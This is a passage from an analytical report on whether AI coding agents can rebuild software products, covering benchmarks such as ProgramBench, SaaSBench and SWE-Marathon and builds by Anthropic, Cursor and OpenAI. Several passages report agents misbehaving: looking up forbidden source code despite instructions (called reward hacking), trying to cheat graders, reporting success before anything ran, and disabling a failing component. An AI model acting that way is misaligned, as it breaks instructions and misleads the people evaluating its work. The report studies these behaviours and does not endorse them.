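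A later experiment supports this explanation. Yang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *ProgramGym*, gave a small model, Qwen3.8-27B, a new scaffold for working on ProgramBench. In one session, the model studies the reference program and writes down what it finds. In a second, it writes the copy from these notes without access to the reference. A third session compares the copy with the reference and lists the differences for the next round of repairs. The scaffold sets the number of rounds in advance, so the model can't stop early. If a repair breaks the program, the scaffold restores the last working version.

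The average share of tests passed rose from 34.87% to 55.71%, higher than Opus 4.7's result, with no change to the model. Training the model on practice programs raised its score to only 42.84%, and combining the training with the new method gave 56.25%, hardly better than the method alone. The list of differences serves much the same purpose as visible tests. But the experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the comparisons and how much from the extra rounds. The scores are also averages of tests passed, and a copy that passes 56% of the tests is still far from a replacement for the original program.

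ProgramBench's specifications may also be incomplete. Yang, Lieret and colleagues checked all 200 tasks and found no test that used a command or option missing from the documentation. But the post *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* reports that the tests for seqtk, a tool for biological sequences, cover two commands missing from the documentation given to the agent building the copy. The agent that wrote the tests knew this. The agent building the copy would have to guess the commands' names. Because a solution must pass every test, a single hidden command can make a task practically impossible.

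One counterexample doesn't explain 200 failures, and another complaint in the discussion of the post is weaker. A reader noticed that the reference program fails some of the tests, about 10% in one case, but the graders ignore those tests as a quality check, so they don't affect the models' scores. A different commenter asks how people would do on the same tasks. If skilled programmers also scored zero under these conditions, we could conclude little from the models' zero.

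*ProgramBench Vetted*, a new set of 50 tasks from Vetto, tries to fix the original's quality problems. Vetto builds tasks of this kind, so it has an interest in finding fault with the original, but its changes are sensible. Five models write tests for each program in up to 15 separate attempts. Vetto then removes duplicates, looks for leaked source code and ways to cheat, and has people decide the unclear cases.

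Removing duplicates makes the share of tests passed more informative, because an agent no longer earns the same credit several times. Removing an unfair test can turn a failure into a perfect score, which removing duplicates can't do. Vetto kept ProgramBench's standard scaffold for its model results, so we can't learn from better tests alone what the same agents could do with more money and feedback. Finding that out would require running one agent on the same programs with and without visible tests, at several budgets.

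### Could the models be remembering the code?

Both teams cut off internet access, and ProgramBench shows why this was wise. In a separate trial, Yang, Lieret and colleagues let four models go online but told them not to look up the source code. A panel of nine language-model judges found that the three stronger models cheated on 20 to 36% of tasks, mostly by looking up the original code. This is a simple case of reward hacking, which means getting a passing grade without doing the intended work.

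The judges often disagreed about what counted as cheating. In one case, Sonnet 4.6 read the code of libraries that the original program used, which happened to be stored on the machine. Five judges called this cheating and four did not.

An agent without internet access can't look up a program's code, but it may have memorized the code in training. Nearly all large models learn from public code, and the MirrorCode programs are open source. Memorization is a known problem with coding benchmarks. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of bug-fixing tasks. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2026) gives flawed tests and leakage into training data as the reasons.

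Epoch therefore screened its programs for memorisation. According to the online summary of the April results, the screen checked for verbatim reproduction, which presumably means testing whether a model could recite the original code. Agents rebuilt several programs that passed the screen, and they failed on programs that showed signs of memorisation. Epoch concludes that memorisation does not dominate the results but may contribute to them.

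The successes are better evidence than the failures. If agents can rebuild programs they can't recite, they must be doing more than reciting. The failures show only that remembering some code isn't enough to rebuild a program. They may also be misleading, because the programs a model remembers best are likely to be well known, and well-known programs may be larger and harder to rebuild than average.

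A test for verbatim recall would also miss less exact kinds of memory. A model that can't reproduce gotree's code might still have learned how its developers organised it, which algorithms they chose and which odd cases they had to handle. Such knowledge would save a lot of experimentation. Epoch keeps three of the 25 programs private, which makes it harder for AI companies to train on the benchmark's tasks, but a model may still have been trained on those programs' code if it is public.

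Copying a program from memory is harder when the agent has to use a different programming language. Agents rebuilt gotree in several languages, so they can't have done it just by reciting the Go version. Yang, Lieret and colleagues tested this on ProgramBench by forbidding models to use the original program's language. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did noticeably worse, all three GPT models improved by 4.2%, and the rest hardly changed. If recall explained most of the scores, nearly every model should have done worse. The drop for the two Opus models might be a sign of some recall, or they may have had good reasons for choosing the original language.

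Vetto argues that having seen a program's code may not help an agent much when it has to work backwards from the program's behaviour. It compares this to the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B often can't infer that B is A. The comparison is suggestive, but agents can often find out a program's name, so they don't have to recognise it from its behaviour before recalling its code. In an early ProgramBench trial with internet access, Opus 4.5 worked out which project it was copying and downloaded the source code from the code-sharing site GitHub. The program's own help text was typically enough to identify the project.

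Memorisation is less of a worry for someone rebuilding a commercial product than for someone designing a benchmark. Models are unlikely to have been trained on Asana's private code, but they have surely been trained on plenty of open-source project trackers, and that knowledge would help a developer copy a commercial one. An unusual product with no public equivalent would be harder to rebuild.

### How a web product differs from a command-line program

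An agent copying gotree can answer almost any question about the original by running one command. The same input should give the same output every time, and a computer can compare two pieces of text instantly.

A help desk used by 50 people is much harder to observe. Its behavior depends on who has logged in, what they are allowed to see, what is in the database and what other people are doing at that moment. To find out what the original does when two employees open the same ticket and both change its status, the developer needs two accounts, a prepared ticket and the right timing. Many other rules, such as who can read a private note or when a customer gets a reminder email, take similar effort to uncover. The developer also can't download the original and run it thousands of times, because it runs on the vendor's servers.

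Comparing the copy with the original is harder too. Web pages contain dates, random identifiers and layouts that change with screen size, so exact matching would reject good copies. Someone has to decide which differences matter. Matching output also isn't enough for software that many people use at once. Yang, Lieret and colleagues acknowledge that a copy could pass ProgramBench's tests while running far more slowly than the original or using far more memory.

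The web product is easier to rebuild in other ways. Citrini's claim covers only the core functions, and customers don't need every error message to match the original exactly. A developer can use the internet, an existing database and ready-made libraries for logging in or drawing charts, all of which MirrorCode forbids. The developer can also correct the agent along the way. A copy might therefore be usable even if it would score zero on ProgramBench.

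Adamczewski sees MirrorCode as a test of whether agents can build any software when given very precise instructions. Nobody had to write such instructions for gotree, because the finished program and its tests already contained them. A developer rebuilding a help desk product has to work out which rules matter to the company and describe them clearly enough for an agent to follow. The 14 hours and $251 don't include any of that work.

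## Can agents build a whole SaaS product from a written specification?

Agents working alone can now build most of a SaaS product from a written specification, but the main feature customers pay for often doesn't work correctly. For example, a scheduling tool may have working logins and a tidy calendar but book two people into the same slot.

The evidence comes mainly from three 2026 benchmarks: SaaSBench (May), SWE-Marathon (June) and SWE-Marathon-Ext (August). In each, the agent reads a product description and builds the product from scratch without human help. The best scores are 21%, 26% and 74% respectively. The benchmarks set different tasks and count success differently, and the same model can score 12% on one and 73% on another, so the rise in the best scores is not a reliable measure of progress over those three months.

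### What the agents have to build

For *SaaSBench*, Ren, Zou and colleagues (2026) wrote specifications for 30 kinds of business software. For each kind, they picked an established open-source program that does the same job as a commercial product. For example, they used Chatwoot, which competes with Zendesk, for the help desk task and Cal.com, which competes with Calendly, for the scheduling task. Researchers and a coding agent then went through each program's source code and wrote down what the program does.

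The specifications average 4,363 lines. They cover the data the product stores, what each type of user may do, the web addresses that other programs use to reach it, and how to install it. A separate file clarifies ambiguous details, such as what happens when someone deletes a record.

The agent also has to use particular technology. In the forum task, based on the discussion software Discourse, it must write the server in Ruby on Rails and the pages in Ember.js. Both must work with a PostgreSQL database and two other programs, Redis and Sidekiq. The forum must have more than a hundred kinds of stored record, five levels of user trust, moderation queues, single sign-on and a plugin system. A company replacing its internal discussion board could do without most of these features.

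Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Marathon*, chose fewer products and made them technically harder. Only five of their 20 tasks are product clones: Slack, the payments service Stripe, Excel, the social network Mastodon and Amazon's file storage service S3. (The others include writing a compiler and training a small language model.)

The Slack clone has to run on three servers at once. It must number the messages in each channel in a single sequence without gaps, even if people post through different servers at the same moment. If one server crashes, the other two have to keep working. The Stripe clone must work with Stripe's own Python library as if it were the real service. The Excel clone needs about 75 functions, pivot tables and live editing by several people. Of the five, Slack is probably the closest to the products in Citrini's claim, although a company copying it for 50 employees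 would be unlikely to need three servers.

*SWE-Marathon-Ext* (Chauhan, Varia and colleagues, 2026) matches the claim more closely. It comes from Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with training data made by experts, and sets 12 tasks based on widely used business products. These include Calendly, Zendesk, the online shop builder Shopify, the project tracker Linear and the customer database HubSpot, and two of the tasks cover different parts of Rippling, a personnel system. The specifications fix how other programs communicate with the product but let the agent choose the technology. Each also contains one deliberately hard requirement central to the product, such as handling time zones correctly for Calendly.

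Desai's employer, Abundant AI, builds training environments for AI companies, so both it and Mercor have some interest in showing that agents still need training. That is a reason to check how they count, but not to dismiss their results.

### Why most SaaSBench builds barely ran

Claude Opus 4.7, working in Claude Code, got the best score on SaaSBench, 20.68%. The average across all eight models was 11.64% in Claude Code and 9.26% in OpenHands, an open-source scaffold. These scores are the average share of the available points, although Ren and colleagues call them pass@1, which usually means the share of attempts that succeed outright. So 20.68% doesn't mean that a fifth of the products worked, and it is quite possible that none did.

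Ren and colleagues examined 480 pieces of the software that two agents built to find out what went wrong. In 63.5% of them, the software never ran reliably. In another 32.1%, it responded when someone opened it, but the database, login or permissions behind it were unfinished. In total, 95.6% failed before reaching the product's own rules, such as who may close a ticket. Typical causes were clashing software packages, half-finished database set-ups, and agents that reported success before anything was running.

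The pieces aren't independent, since a server that won't start breaks everything that relies on it. Two agents also may not be typical of the rest. But the scores support the same conclusion. Even Opus 4.7 earned only 23% of the points for getting the software installed and running.

Many of the agents also stopped early. In OpenHands, GPT-5.4 spent an average of seven minutes and 16 seconds on each product and Opus 4.7 spent about 30 minutes, although both had three hours. By comparison, Opus 4.7 worked for 14 hours on the program it rebuilt for Epoch AI.

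The instructions may have encouraged this. They require the agent to implement everything in the specification, but the "Success Condition" paragraph requires only that the server be reachable. The agents also had no visible tests to show how much was missing.

More time would not be enough by itself. MiniMax M2.7 took nearly eight times as many steps as GPT-5.4 and scored slightly lower, and Kimi K2.6 spent over two hours on each product and scored 8%. SWE-Marathon found a similar pattern. Within each task, the fifth of attempts that used the fewest tokens passed 11.3% of the time, and the fifth that used the most passed 8.3%. This doesn't prove that a bigger budget is useless, because an agent that gets stuck will use more tokens than one that finishes quickly.

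SaaSBench's finer comparisons are unreliable because each agent had only one attempt at each product. On five products for managing data and content, Opus 4.7 scored 8% in OpenHands and 37% in Claude Code. On seven products for dealing with customers, it scored 36% in OpenHands and 22% in Claude Code. The scaffolds may suit different products, but luck probably explains much of these differences.

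SaaSBench shows that in spring 2026, agents working alone from a large specification with a fixed set of technologies usually failed at the set-up. It provides much less evidence about whether they could have handled the business rules, because they so rarely got that far.

### How the grading rule changes the score

Suppose an agent has built a booking tool, and graders score it with 100 checks worth one point each. 80 would pass if each were tested on its own. One of the 20 failures is that users can't create a new type of meeting, such as a 30-minute call. Another 60 checks cover what people do with meeting types, such as booking, moving or cancelling a call. 50 of those would pass if the graders added a meeting type to the database themselves.

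If every check counts separately, the build scores 80%. If a check can earn points only when the checks it depends on have passed, all 60 later checks score zero and the build gets 30%. If only a perfect product passes, it fails. The scores change as follows when somebody repairs the build:

| State of the build | Each check counts separately | Dependent checks | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
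| As the agent left it | 80% | 30% | Fail |
| Meeting types repaired | 81% | 81% | Fail |
| One minor fault left | 99% | 99% | Fail |
| No faults left | 100% | 100% | Pass |

One repair raises the score by 51 points when the checks are dependent, but by only one point when they are separate. Under all-or-nothing grading, a product that needs 20 repairs fails until all 20 are made.

SaaSBench uses 5,370 dependent checks. In the forum task, for example, the graders can test search only after creating a topic, which requires a working administrator account. Some checks give partial credit for completing some of their steps, but security checks must pass completely. A language model judges matters such as page layout.

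Ren and colleagues say they skip the dependent checks to avoid penalising an agent repeatedly for one basic fault. But their formula still counts the skipped checks towards the maximum score, so the agent loses those points anyway. It would often lose them under ordinary tests too, because a test that tries to book a call will fail if there are no meeting types. The gap between 80% and 30% in the example is therefore larger than usual.

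SWE-Marathon gives no partial credit. In its compiler task, one agent stopped with 778 of 780 visible tests passing, and the run scored zero. Most of the product clones must pass ordinary tests and a check by a second AI agent, which opens the finished product in a browser and tries to use it as a person would. The final grade is the lower of the two results. One Slack clone passed all its server tests, but new users couldn't get past the registration window.

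This second stage improves on tests of the server alone, because a product that nobody can sign up for is useless however good its code is. But the scoring is so strict that a Slack clone with a confusing menu can get zero, the same as one that never starts.

Desai and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and scaffold, and none passed more than 30% of its attempts. In a conference talk, AI Engineer's *SWE-Marathon* (2026), Desai reports that Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code did best, at 26%, and that GPT-5.5 in Codex reached 12%. The talk's figures differ slightly from the paper's. Agents tried to cheat the grading in 13.8% of runs, but no attempt to cheat earned a pass.

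Those rates cover all 20 tasks. Desai and colleagues published no separate pass rates for the five clones and left the clones out of their analysis of failures. The clones make up 25% of the tasks, so an agent with an overall rate of 26% could have passed every clone and almost nothing else, or no clones at all. SWE-Marathon therefore doesn't prove that agents can't copy Slack.

SWE-Marathon-Ext gives partial credit. Half of the score comes from 39 to 187 ordinary tests per product, and the other half from the share of jobs an agent can complete using the product in a browser. If that agent could complete 60% of its jobs in the imaginary booking tool, the tool would score 70%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 74% on average, GPT-5.5 73%, Grok 4.5 67% and Claude Opus 4.8 65%. The other four models scored between 27% and 42%.

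Newer models explain little of the difference in scores, since some of the same models scored very differently across benchmarks. GPT-5.5 scored 12% on SWE-Marathon and 73% on SWE-Marathon-Ext, while Opus 4.8 scored 26% and 65%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 8% to 10% on SaaSBench and 34% on SWE-Marathon-Ext. Grading explains part of this. SaaSBench's longer list of features and fixed technology probably do too, since an agent that can choose its own tools can pick ones that are easy to set up. Nobody has separated these causes by running one agent on the same product under different rules.

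The results in SWE-Marathon-Ext allow a rough estimate of how its builds would have done under all-or-nothing grading. Each product has 24 builds, three by each of the eight models. For Figma, HubSpot and Zapier, there was a group of tests that no build passed. For the other three products, only one Notion build, two Shopify builds and six Calendly builds avoided the most common fault that Chauhan and colleagues describe for each product. So at most nine of these 144 builds could have been perfect, and the true number is probably lower.

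### What newer models score

In July, newer models did better on SWE-Marathon. A table published by Kimi (2026), the model brand of the Chinese company Moonshot, lists 42% for its own Kimi K3, 40% for Claude Opus 4.8, 39% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 35% for Claude Fable 5. It lists GPT-5.5 at 14%.

The 26% and 42% figures don't show a rise over a month or so. Opus 4.8 scored 14 points higher in Moonshot's table than in Desai's talk, even though the model and scaffold were the same. The table reports Opus 4.8 at its highest effort level, which may explain part of the difference.

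The gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol looks more like real progress, but Moonshot doesn't say who ran GPT-5.5 or with which scaffold. On SWE-Marathon-Ext, where Mercor tested both under the same conditions, the two scored one point apart. The safest conclusion is that by the summer of 2026, the best agents passed roughly two in five of these demanding projects. Again, there are no separate results for the clones.

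OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, so 74% on SWE-Marathon-Ext is probably also below what the best agents can do now.

### Faults that a demonstration would not show

Agents are good at the parts common to all business software. Across all the builds in SWE-Marathon-Ext, 79% of the login tests passed, compared with 53% of the tests for creating and editing records, 50% for handling simultaneous requests and 43% for anything involving time.

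Simultaneous requests cause overselling. Suppose two customers try to buy the last lamp in a shop at the same moment. The software checks the stock for the first order and finds one lamp. Before it records that sale, it checks the stock for the second order and finds the same lamp, so both orders go through. The usual remedy is to check and update the stock in a single step that no other order can interrupt.

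Chauhan and colleagues were able to sell the last item twice in 22 of the 24 Shopify builds. They don't say which models produced the other two, but even if both came from the four best models, ten of those models' 12 builds oversold, so weak models can't explain the result. Sixteen of the 24 Calendly builds had the same fault, letting two people book one slot.

Agents have even more trouble with time. When the clocks go forward in spring, much of the United States skips the hour from 2 to 3 a.m. Eighteen of the 24 Calendly builds offered appointments in that hour because the agent had calculated with ordinary clock times without consulting a database of time zone rules. In Rippling, the rate at which employees earn leave changes after a certain time with the company. Seventeen of 24 builds got the rate slightly wrong at that point, and the error carried over into the employee's later balance.

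Many builds also accepted input they should have rejected. In 23 of the 24 Notion builds, the software saved a malformed date or an invalid option. The most worrying fault was in 18 of the 24 Figma builds, where users could open other accounts' private workspaces.

A company that copies a product for its own use could live with some of these faults for a while. Two people rarely buy a small shop's last item at the same instant, and meetings at half past two in the morning are also rare. Citrini's claim explicitly allows the copy to mishandle unusual cases. Still, a single sale of stock it doesn't have might lose the company goodwill worth more than a month's subscription. Private workspaces that anyone can open are a more serious fault, because it needs no unlucky timing and, in a personnel system, could expose salaries or medical notes from the first day.

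Chauhan and colleagues also argue that agents handle the basics of each product and fail at its core. For Calendly, 84% of the tests of basic functions passed, but only 33% of the scheduling tests did. For Shopify, the figures for basic and core functions were 72% and 8%. However, the chart compares each product's best group of tests with its worst, and almost any product would show a gap that way. The core scores of 0% for HubSpot and Zapier and 2% for Notion are also identical to those products' scores on a group of browser tests, so they may reflect broken pages more than faulty underlying logic.

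When 24 builds by eight models all fail the same group of tests, the tests may also be at fault. Mercor's experts wrote a reference version of each product that passes every test, but they may have known what the tests would check, while the agents had only the specification. The counts of particular faults are stronger evidence, because selling the same lamp twice is clearly wrong even to someone who hasn't seen the specification.

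The two halves of the score also catch different mistakes. GPT-5.5's copies of HubSpot passed about 85% of the ordinary tests, but the browser agent could complete only about 14% of its jobs, because the functions existed but users had no way to reach them. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to make the opposite mistake. Some of its builds showed a change as saved when the stored data was wrong or hadn't changed.

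GPT-5.6 Sol ranks first overall because of its interfaces, but it failed 30% of the tests of simultaneous requests, time and invalid input, while GPT-5.5 failed 19%. Someone who compared the two by clicking through their products would probably prefer GPT-5.6 Sol, and might end up with the less reliable database.

### What the tests leave out

All three benchmarks test an agent working alone, while the developer in Citrini's claim has weeks to steer it. Ren and colleagues expect an agent to score higher in ordinary use than on SaaSBench, because a person would supply missing information and stop it from making bad decisions. They are surely right, but we don't know how much a person would help, because none of the three teams ran the same tasks with a developer directing the agent.

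How much a developer helps probably depends on how visible the fault is. Anyone would notice software that doesn't start, a registration window that won't close or an agent that stops after seven minutes, and would tell the agent to keep working. Most of the failures Ren and colleagues examined were this visible. A developer could get past many of them in the first few days, although other faults would then appear.

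Overselling is much harder to notice, because the shop works normally until two customers buy the last item at the same time. A developer who has built a shop before will ask the agent to prevent this and to write a test that sends two orders at once, but someone without that experience may not find the problem until a customer complains. Citrini's claim therefore depends heavily on the developer being "competent".

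The benchmarks are also stricter than most companies would be. A SaaSBench product has to use the exact web addresses and data formats in the specification, or it will fail the graders' checks. A good help desk with different addresses could score close to zero. A company that builds its own help desk can choose any addresses, as long as its other software doesn't depend on the old ones.

On the other hand, the agents are given a specification that a real developer would have to write. Ren and colleagues consulted the original source code when writing their specifications, and two more people checked each one against the program. A developer copying Zendesk wouldn't have its source code. A description of Zendesk's core functions could be far shorter than 4,363 lines, but the time spent writing it still counts toward the "weeks".

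Moving a customer's existing data into the new product would make the job harder, and the benchmarks don't include this step. A company that replaces its help desk may have ten years of tickets, with attachments, duplicate customers, custom fields and dates in three formats. A copy that accepts malformed dates, as nearly all the Notion builds did, might import all of this without raising an error and then produce wrong reports for months.

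Real use also involves many people at once. SWE-Marathon partly tests this by putting the Slack clone under load and shutting down one of its servers. Chauhan and colleagues suggest going further by testing each finished product with many simulated users who compete for the same stock and appointments. That would catch more faults like overselling before customers encountered them, but it still wouldn't test how well the product works after later changes.

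## What have AI companies' own large software builds shown?

AI companies' own builds show that agents can write programs of 100,000 lines or more that run, provided that engineers put a lot of work into the tests and set-up around the agents. In these projects, unlike in the benchmark runs, a person watched what went wrong and changed the conditions. This makes the projects closer to ordinary software development, but makes it harder to tell how much of the result came from the agents.

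### Anthropic's C compiler

A compiler translates the code people write into instructions a processor can run. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, wanted a C compiler that could compile Linux. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, he describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it in the programming language Rust, without internet access.

Each agent worked on its own copy of the code, and a simple loop started a new session whenever the last one ended. An agent claimed a task by creating a text file named after it. If two agents claimed the same task, Git, the system that merged their changes, forced the second to pick another. No agent was in charge, so most took whatever problem looked most obvious, while a few had standing jobs such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation.

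The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and it cost just under $20,000. Even if all 16 agents ran around the clock, the average session lasted less than three hours, so this was not one agent working for two weeks.

The resulting 100,000-line compiler can build a working version of Linux for three families of processors. It also compiles the database PostgreSQL and the video converter FFmpeg, and it passes 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites.

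The compiler can't replace GCC, the free compiler that many Linux developers use. Even with every optimisation on, it produces less efficient programs than GCC does with none. It also relies on GCC to compile the code for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, because its own output for that stage is over 60 kilobytes and the Linux limit is 32 kilobytes. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults but didn't fully succeed, because new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked.

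Carlini wrote none of the compiler, but he worked on almost everything around it. He collected test suites, wrote scripts to build real programs with the compiler, and designed tests for new kinds of mistakes as he noticed them. When agents began to break old features late in the project, he added automatic checks to prevent this. He also added a fast mode that ran only 1% or 10% of the tests, because the agents would otherwise spend hours testing.

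Anthropic published the code with its full history, and Chris Lattner, who started the compiler project LLVM, inspected it. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) calls it a "competent textbook implementation", like something a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project. He considers that remarkable. He also found design choices that seemed aimed at passing the tests, and he doubts that the compiler will do well on code unlike the tests. Carlini had already acknowledged that passing tests rarely mean the job is done.

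Lattner also writes that GCC and LLVM are clearly in Claude's training data, and that Claude in effect translated large parts of them into Rust. Other observers found files that closely resemble existing ones. Carlini calls the project a "clean-room implementation" because the agents had no internet access, but the term usually means that the developers have never seen the original code. Lattner learned from GCC himself and sees nothing wrong with Claude doing so. Still, a C compiler is close to a best case for a model trained on decades of compiler code.

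### Cursor's web browser

Cursor sells a code editor with built-in agents. In January 2026 its chief executive, Michael Truell, announced that a swarm of agents had run for a week without human help and built a web browser that "kind of works". *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the post drew over 6 million views. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin, the engineer behind the project, reported more than a million lines of code.

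Lin tried several ways of organising the agents. A single agent lost track of the project and kept declaring success too early. Next he had agents of equal status coordinate through one shared file, which they had to lock before editing. They held the lock too long or forgot to release it, so 20 agents did the work of one to three. They also avoided hard tasks, because no agent was responsible for the whole project.

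Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes the final design, a hierarchy of agents, in detail. A planner is responsible for the entire goal and writes tasks but no code. It can hand parts of the project to subplanners, which do the same for their parts. Each worker completes one task in its own copy of the code, then sends a written report to the planner that requested it, including any concerns and any departures from the plan. At the peak, about 2,000 agents ran at once, Lin said in an interview, *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026).

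Once a run had started, people could stop it but not steer it. Between runs, Lin changed the instructions considerably. The first version had a structure that could never have grown into a full browser. In other runs, agents spent their time on obscure features of web standards until he told them what mattered. He also gave them the standards, and reference images of web pages to compare with screenshots of their own output.

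Two days after Cursor's announcement, a developer who writes as embedding-shapes tried to build the browser and got 34 errors. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026), the developer reports finding no version that compiled cleanly among the last 100 versions of the code. Cursor had also provided no build instructions.

Cursor soon added instructions, and on 19 January the programmer Simon Willison got the browser to run. He reported in *4 posts tagged “browser-challenge”* (Willison, 2026) that pages were legible and mostly correct, with obvious glitches such as a huge plus sign near Google's search button. An agent had disabled the browser's unfinished engine for JavaScript, which most modern websites need.

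Lin says some versions were broken because he allowed small errors on purpose. When he required every change to be perfect, a single typo could halt the whole swarm, as many agents rushed to fix it and got in each other's way. When he allowed some errors, they appeared and disappeared at a steady rate, and a final clean-up could produce a working version. This seems a sensible way to run hundreds of agents, but it doesn't explain why Cursor announced the browser before it had a version that other people could build.

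Critics also questioned whether the browser was built "from scratch", because the agents had used an existing library for part of the page layout. Lin told Willison that he had never specified which parts the agents had to write themselves. In a later run, the agents were not allowed to use certain libraries.

The browser is also far larger than it needs to be. Oliver Medhurst, a former Mozilla engineer, told the news site The Register that two independent browser engines, Ladybird and Servo, do much more with about a million lines each. He is impressed that the browser somewhat works, but calls it "definitely not a good browser engine" in *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*. Lin mentions trillions of tokens but gives no price. The opinion piece *Cursor is better at marketing than coding* estimates 10 to 20 trillion tokens, which would probably have cost millions of dollars.

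The strongest challenge to Cursor's result came from embedding-shapes, who spent three days directing a single Codex agent and produced a basic browser in 20,000 lines of Rust, with no third-party Rust libraries. Willison opened his own blog in it, and the page looked right except for a missing image. No one ran the same tests on both browsers, and Cursor's probably handles more of the web. But much of what had impressed people about Cursor's browser evidently didn't require thousands of agents. Willison later wrote that he was still waiting for concrete evidence that swarms of agents are worthwhile.

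### A better-documented build: SQLite

Cursor supplied some of that evidence in July. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin (2026) admits that the browser "fell far short of polished software" and describes a much more careful experiment, in which agents had to rebuild the database SQLite in Rust from its documentation alone. Cursor gave its old and new swarms the same models and the same time, then graded both on unseen tests of SQL, the language for querying databases.

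With the model Grok 4.5, the new swarm passed 80% of the tests in four hours. The old swarm did so badly that Cursor paused it before its second hour. The Decoder attributes the old swarm's poor performance to merge conflicts, which arise when agents change the same code in incompatible ways. It also reports that every configuration of the new swarm reached 100%. The cost ranged from $1,339 to $10,565 depending on which models planned and which wrote the code, according to Hyrax's company blog post *Harness > Model* (2026).

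The SQLite experiment is better evidence than the browser because it includes hidden tests, a reported cost and a failed run under the same conditions. No model fully rebuilt SQLite on ProgramBench, but that doesn't conflict with Cursor's result, because ProgramBench used different tests and much smaller budgets. Even Cursor's cheapest run cost about 350 times Opus 4.7's average cost per ProgramBench program.

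A perfect score on sqllogictest, the public test suite used, doesn't make the copy equivalent to SQLite. The suite checks whether queries return the right answers, but it isn't designed to check speed or whether data survives a power cut during a write. The models have also very likely seen SQLite's public source code in training.

### OpenAI's product with no hand-written code

In late August 2025 a team at OpenAI started building a software product under the rule that no person would write any of its code. Lopopolo (2026) reports in *Harness engineering* that five months later the product had about a million lines of code, all written by Codex. Hundreds of OpenAI employees and some outside testers had used it.

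The agents had much more human direction than those in the other builds. Three engineers, and later seven, decided what to build, turned users' feedback into requirements and checked the results. For each change, an engineer described a task, and Codex wrote the code, ran the app to test it and asked other agents for reviews. It then revised the change until those agents approved it, and often merged it. Some runs lasted more than six hours, often overnight.

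The engineers also divided each area of the product into fixed layers, and automatic checks rejected code that connected the layers in forbidden ways. The error messages included instructions for the agent on how to fix the problem. Lopopolo writes that teams usually postpone rules like these until they have hundreds of engineers.

Progress was slow at first because the agents lacked the tools and structure they needed. Later, poor coding patterns spread because Codex copies what it finds in existing code. For a while the team spent every Friday cleaning up what it called "AI slop". It then wrote its preferences down as rules and had agents regularly find and fix violations.

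Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time needed to write the code by hand. Three to seven engineers worked for five months, which is 15 to 35 months of work in total, so the estimate implies that one engineer would have needed roughly 12 to 29 years. He doesn't explain how the team arrived at it. The comparison also favors the agents, because the million lines include documentation and internal tools, and people writing by hand would probably have written much less. It would be fairer to compare against the time a similar team needs to build a product that does the same things by hand.

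This is the hardest of the builds to check. Lopopolo doesn't name the product, link to its code or give its cost, so outsiders have to rely on his account. He acknowledges that it is unknown whether code written entirely by agents will stay coherent over years.

OpenAI engineer Brian Yang described a later, faster project at a conference in November 2026. He said that Codex agents had built ChatGPT's advertising product in six weeks, again with no human-written code. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) calls it a $100 million product and reports that engineers tested it in layers and reviewed changes in batches. Yang also warned of low-quality code and unsafe actions by agents. The build is newer than the SQLite experiment but has less public documentation. The $100 million is a poor measure of the software because an advertising product inside ChatGPT starts with a very large audience.

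### How agents turn short sessions into a large program

Opus 4.6 has a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, yet it wrote a compiler that can build Linux. These results are compatible because no single session had to complete the whole project. Each session made a small change, a test showed whether the change worked, and the next session started from the improved code.

This method only works if the test is good. Carlini warns that Claude will solve the wrong problem unless the test is nearly perfect. Compilers suit the method well because large test suites already exist and the results for almost any program can be checked against GCC's. OpenAI's team had no finished product to compare with, so its engineers had to write requirements and judge results throughout. The SQLite agents are a partial exception. They never saw the tests used for grading, but they had an 835-page manual that described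 the correct behaviour in detail.

The work also has to be divisible. The compiler work was easy to divide at first, because hundreds of tests were failing for different reasons and each agent could pick one. That may be why Carlini's 16 equal agents managed without a planner, while Lin's 20 did not. Carlini's agents also claimed tasks in a simpler way, with a separate file for each task and no shared file to lock.

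The method stopped working when the agents moved on to compiling Linux. Linux consists of thousands of source files, and a mistake in compiling one of them can stop the whole system from starting. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes.

Carlini got around this by compiling most of the files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the combined system worked, the fault wasn't in the files Claude's compiler had handled. If it failed, the test switched some of those files to GCC and tried again to narrow down which ones were causing the failure. Agents could then look for different bugs in different files at the same time.

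Training on checkable tasks can't fully explain why agents do so well on large software projects. The Linux task had a clear pass-or-fail test from the start, yet 16 agents got stuck on it and needed a person to find a way to divide the problem. A single agent might have worked through the bugs one by one, though much more slowly.

Finally, an agent starting a new session has to find out what happened in earlier ones. Carlini told agents to keep progress notes, and agents stuck on a bug often listed the fixes that had failed. Lin had agents regularly rewrite their notes instead of adding to them, so that old plans wouldn't mislead the agents. OpenAI's team first tried one long instruction file, but it soon went out of date and left less room for the task. They replaced it with an index of about 100 lines that pointed to more detailed documents, and had an agent look for outdated documents.

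### How far the builds support the two claims

All these accounts come from companies that sell the agents or the models behind them, and each company chose which projects to publicise. When Cursor announced the browser, it also had agents working on a Windows 7 emulator and a copy of Excel that had already reached 1.6 million lines, according to The Decoder. The Excel copy would be more relevant to business software than a browser, but a line count doesn't show whether it works.

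The companies have disclosed some failures. Carlini had given earlier Claude models the same compiler project. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. Lin acknowledged that Cursor's old swarm had struggled with SQLite. These disclosures help show progress between models and between designs, but a buyer can't use them to estimate how often a new project would succeed.

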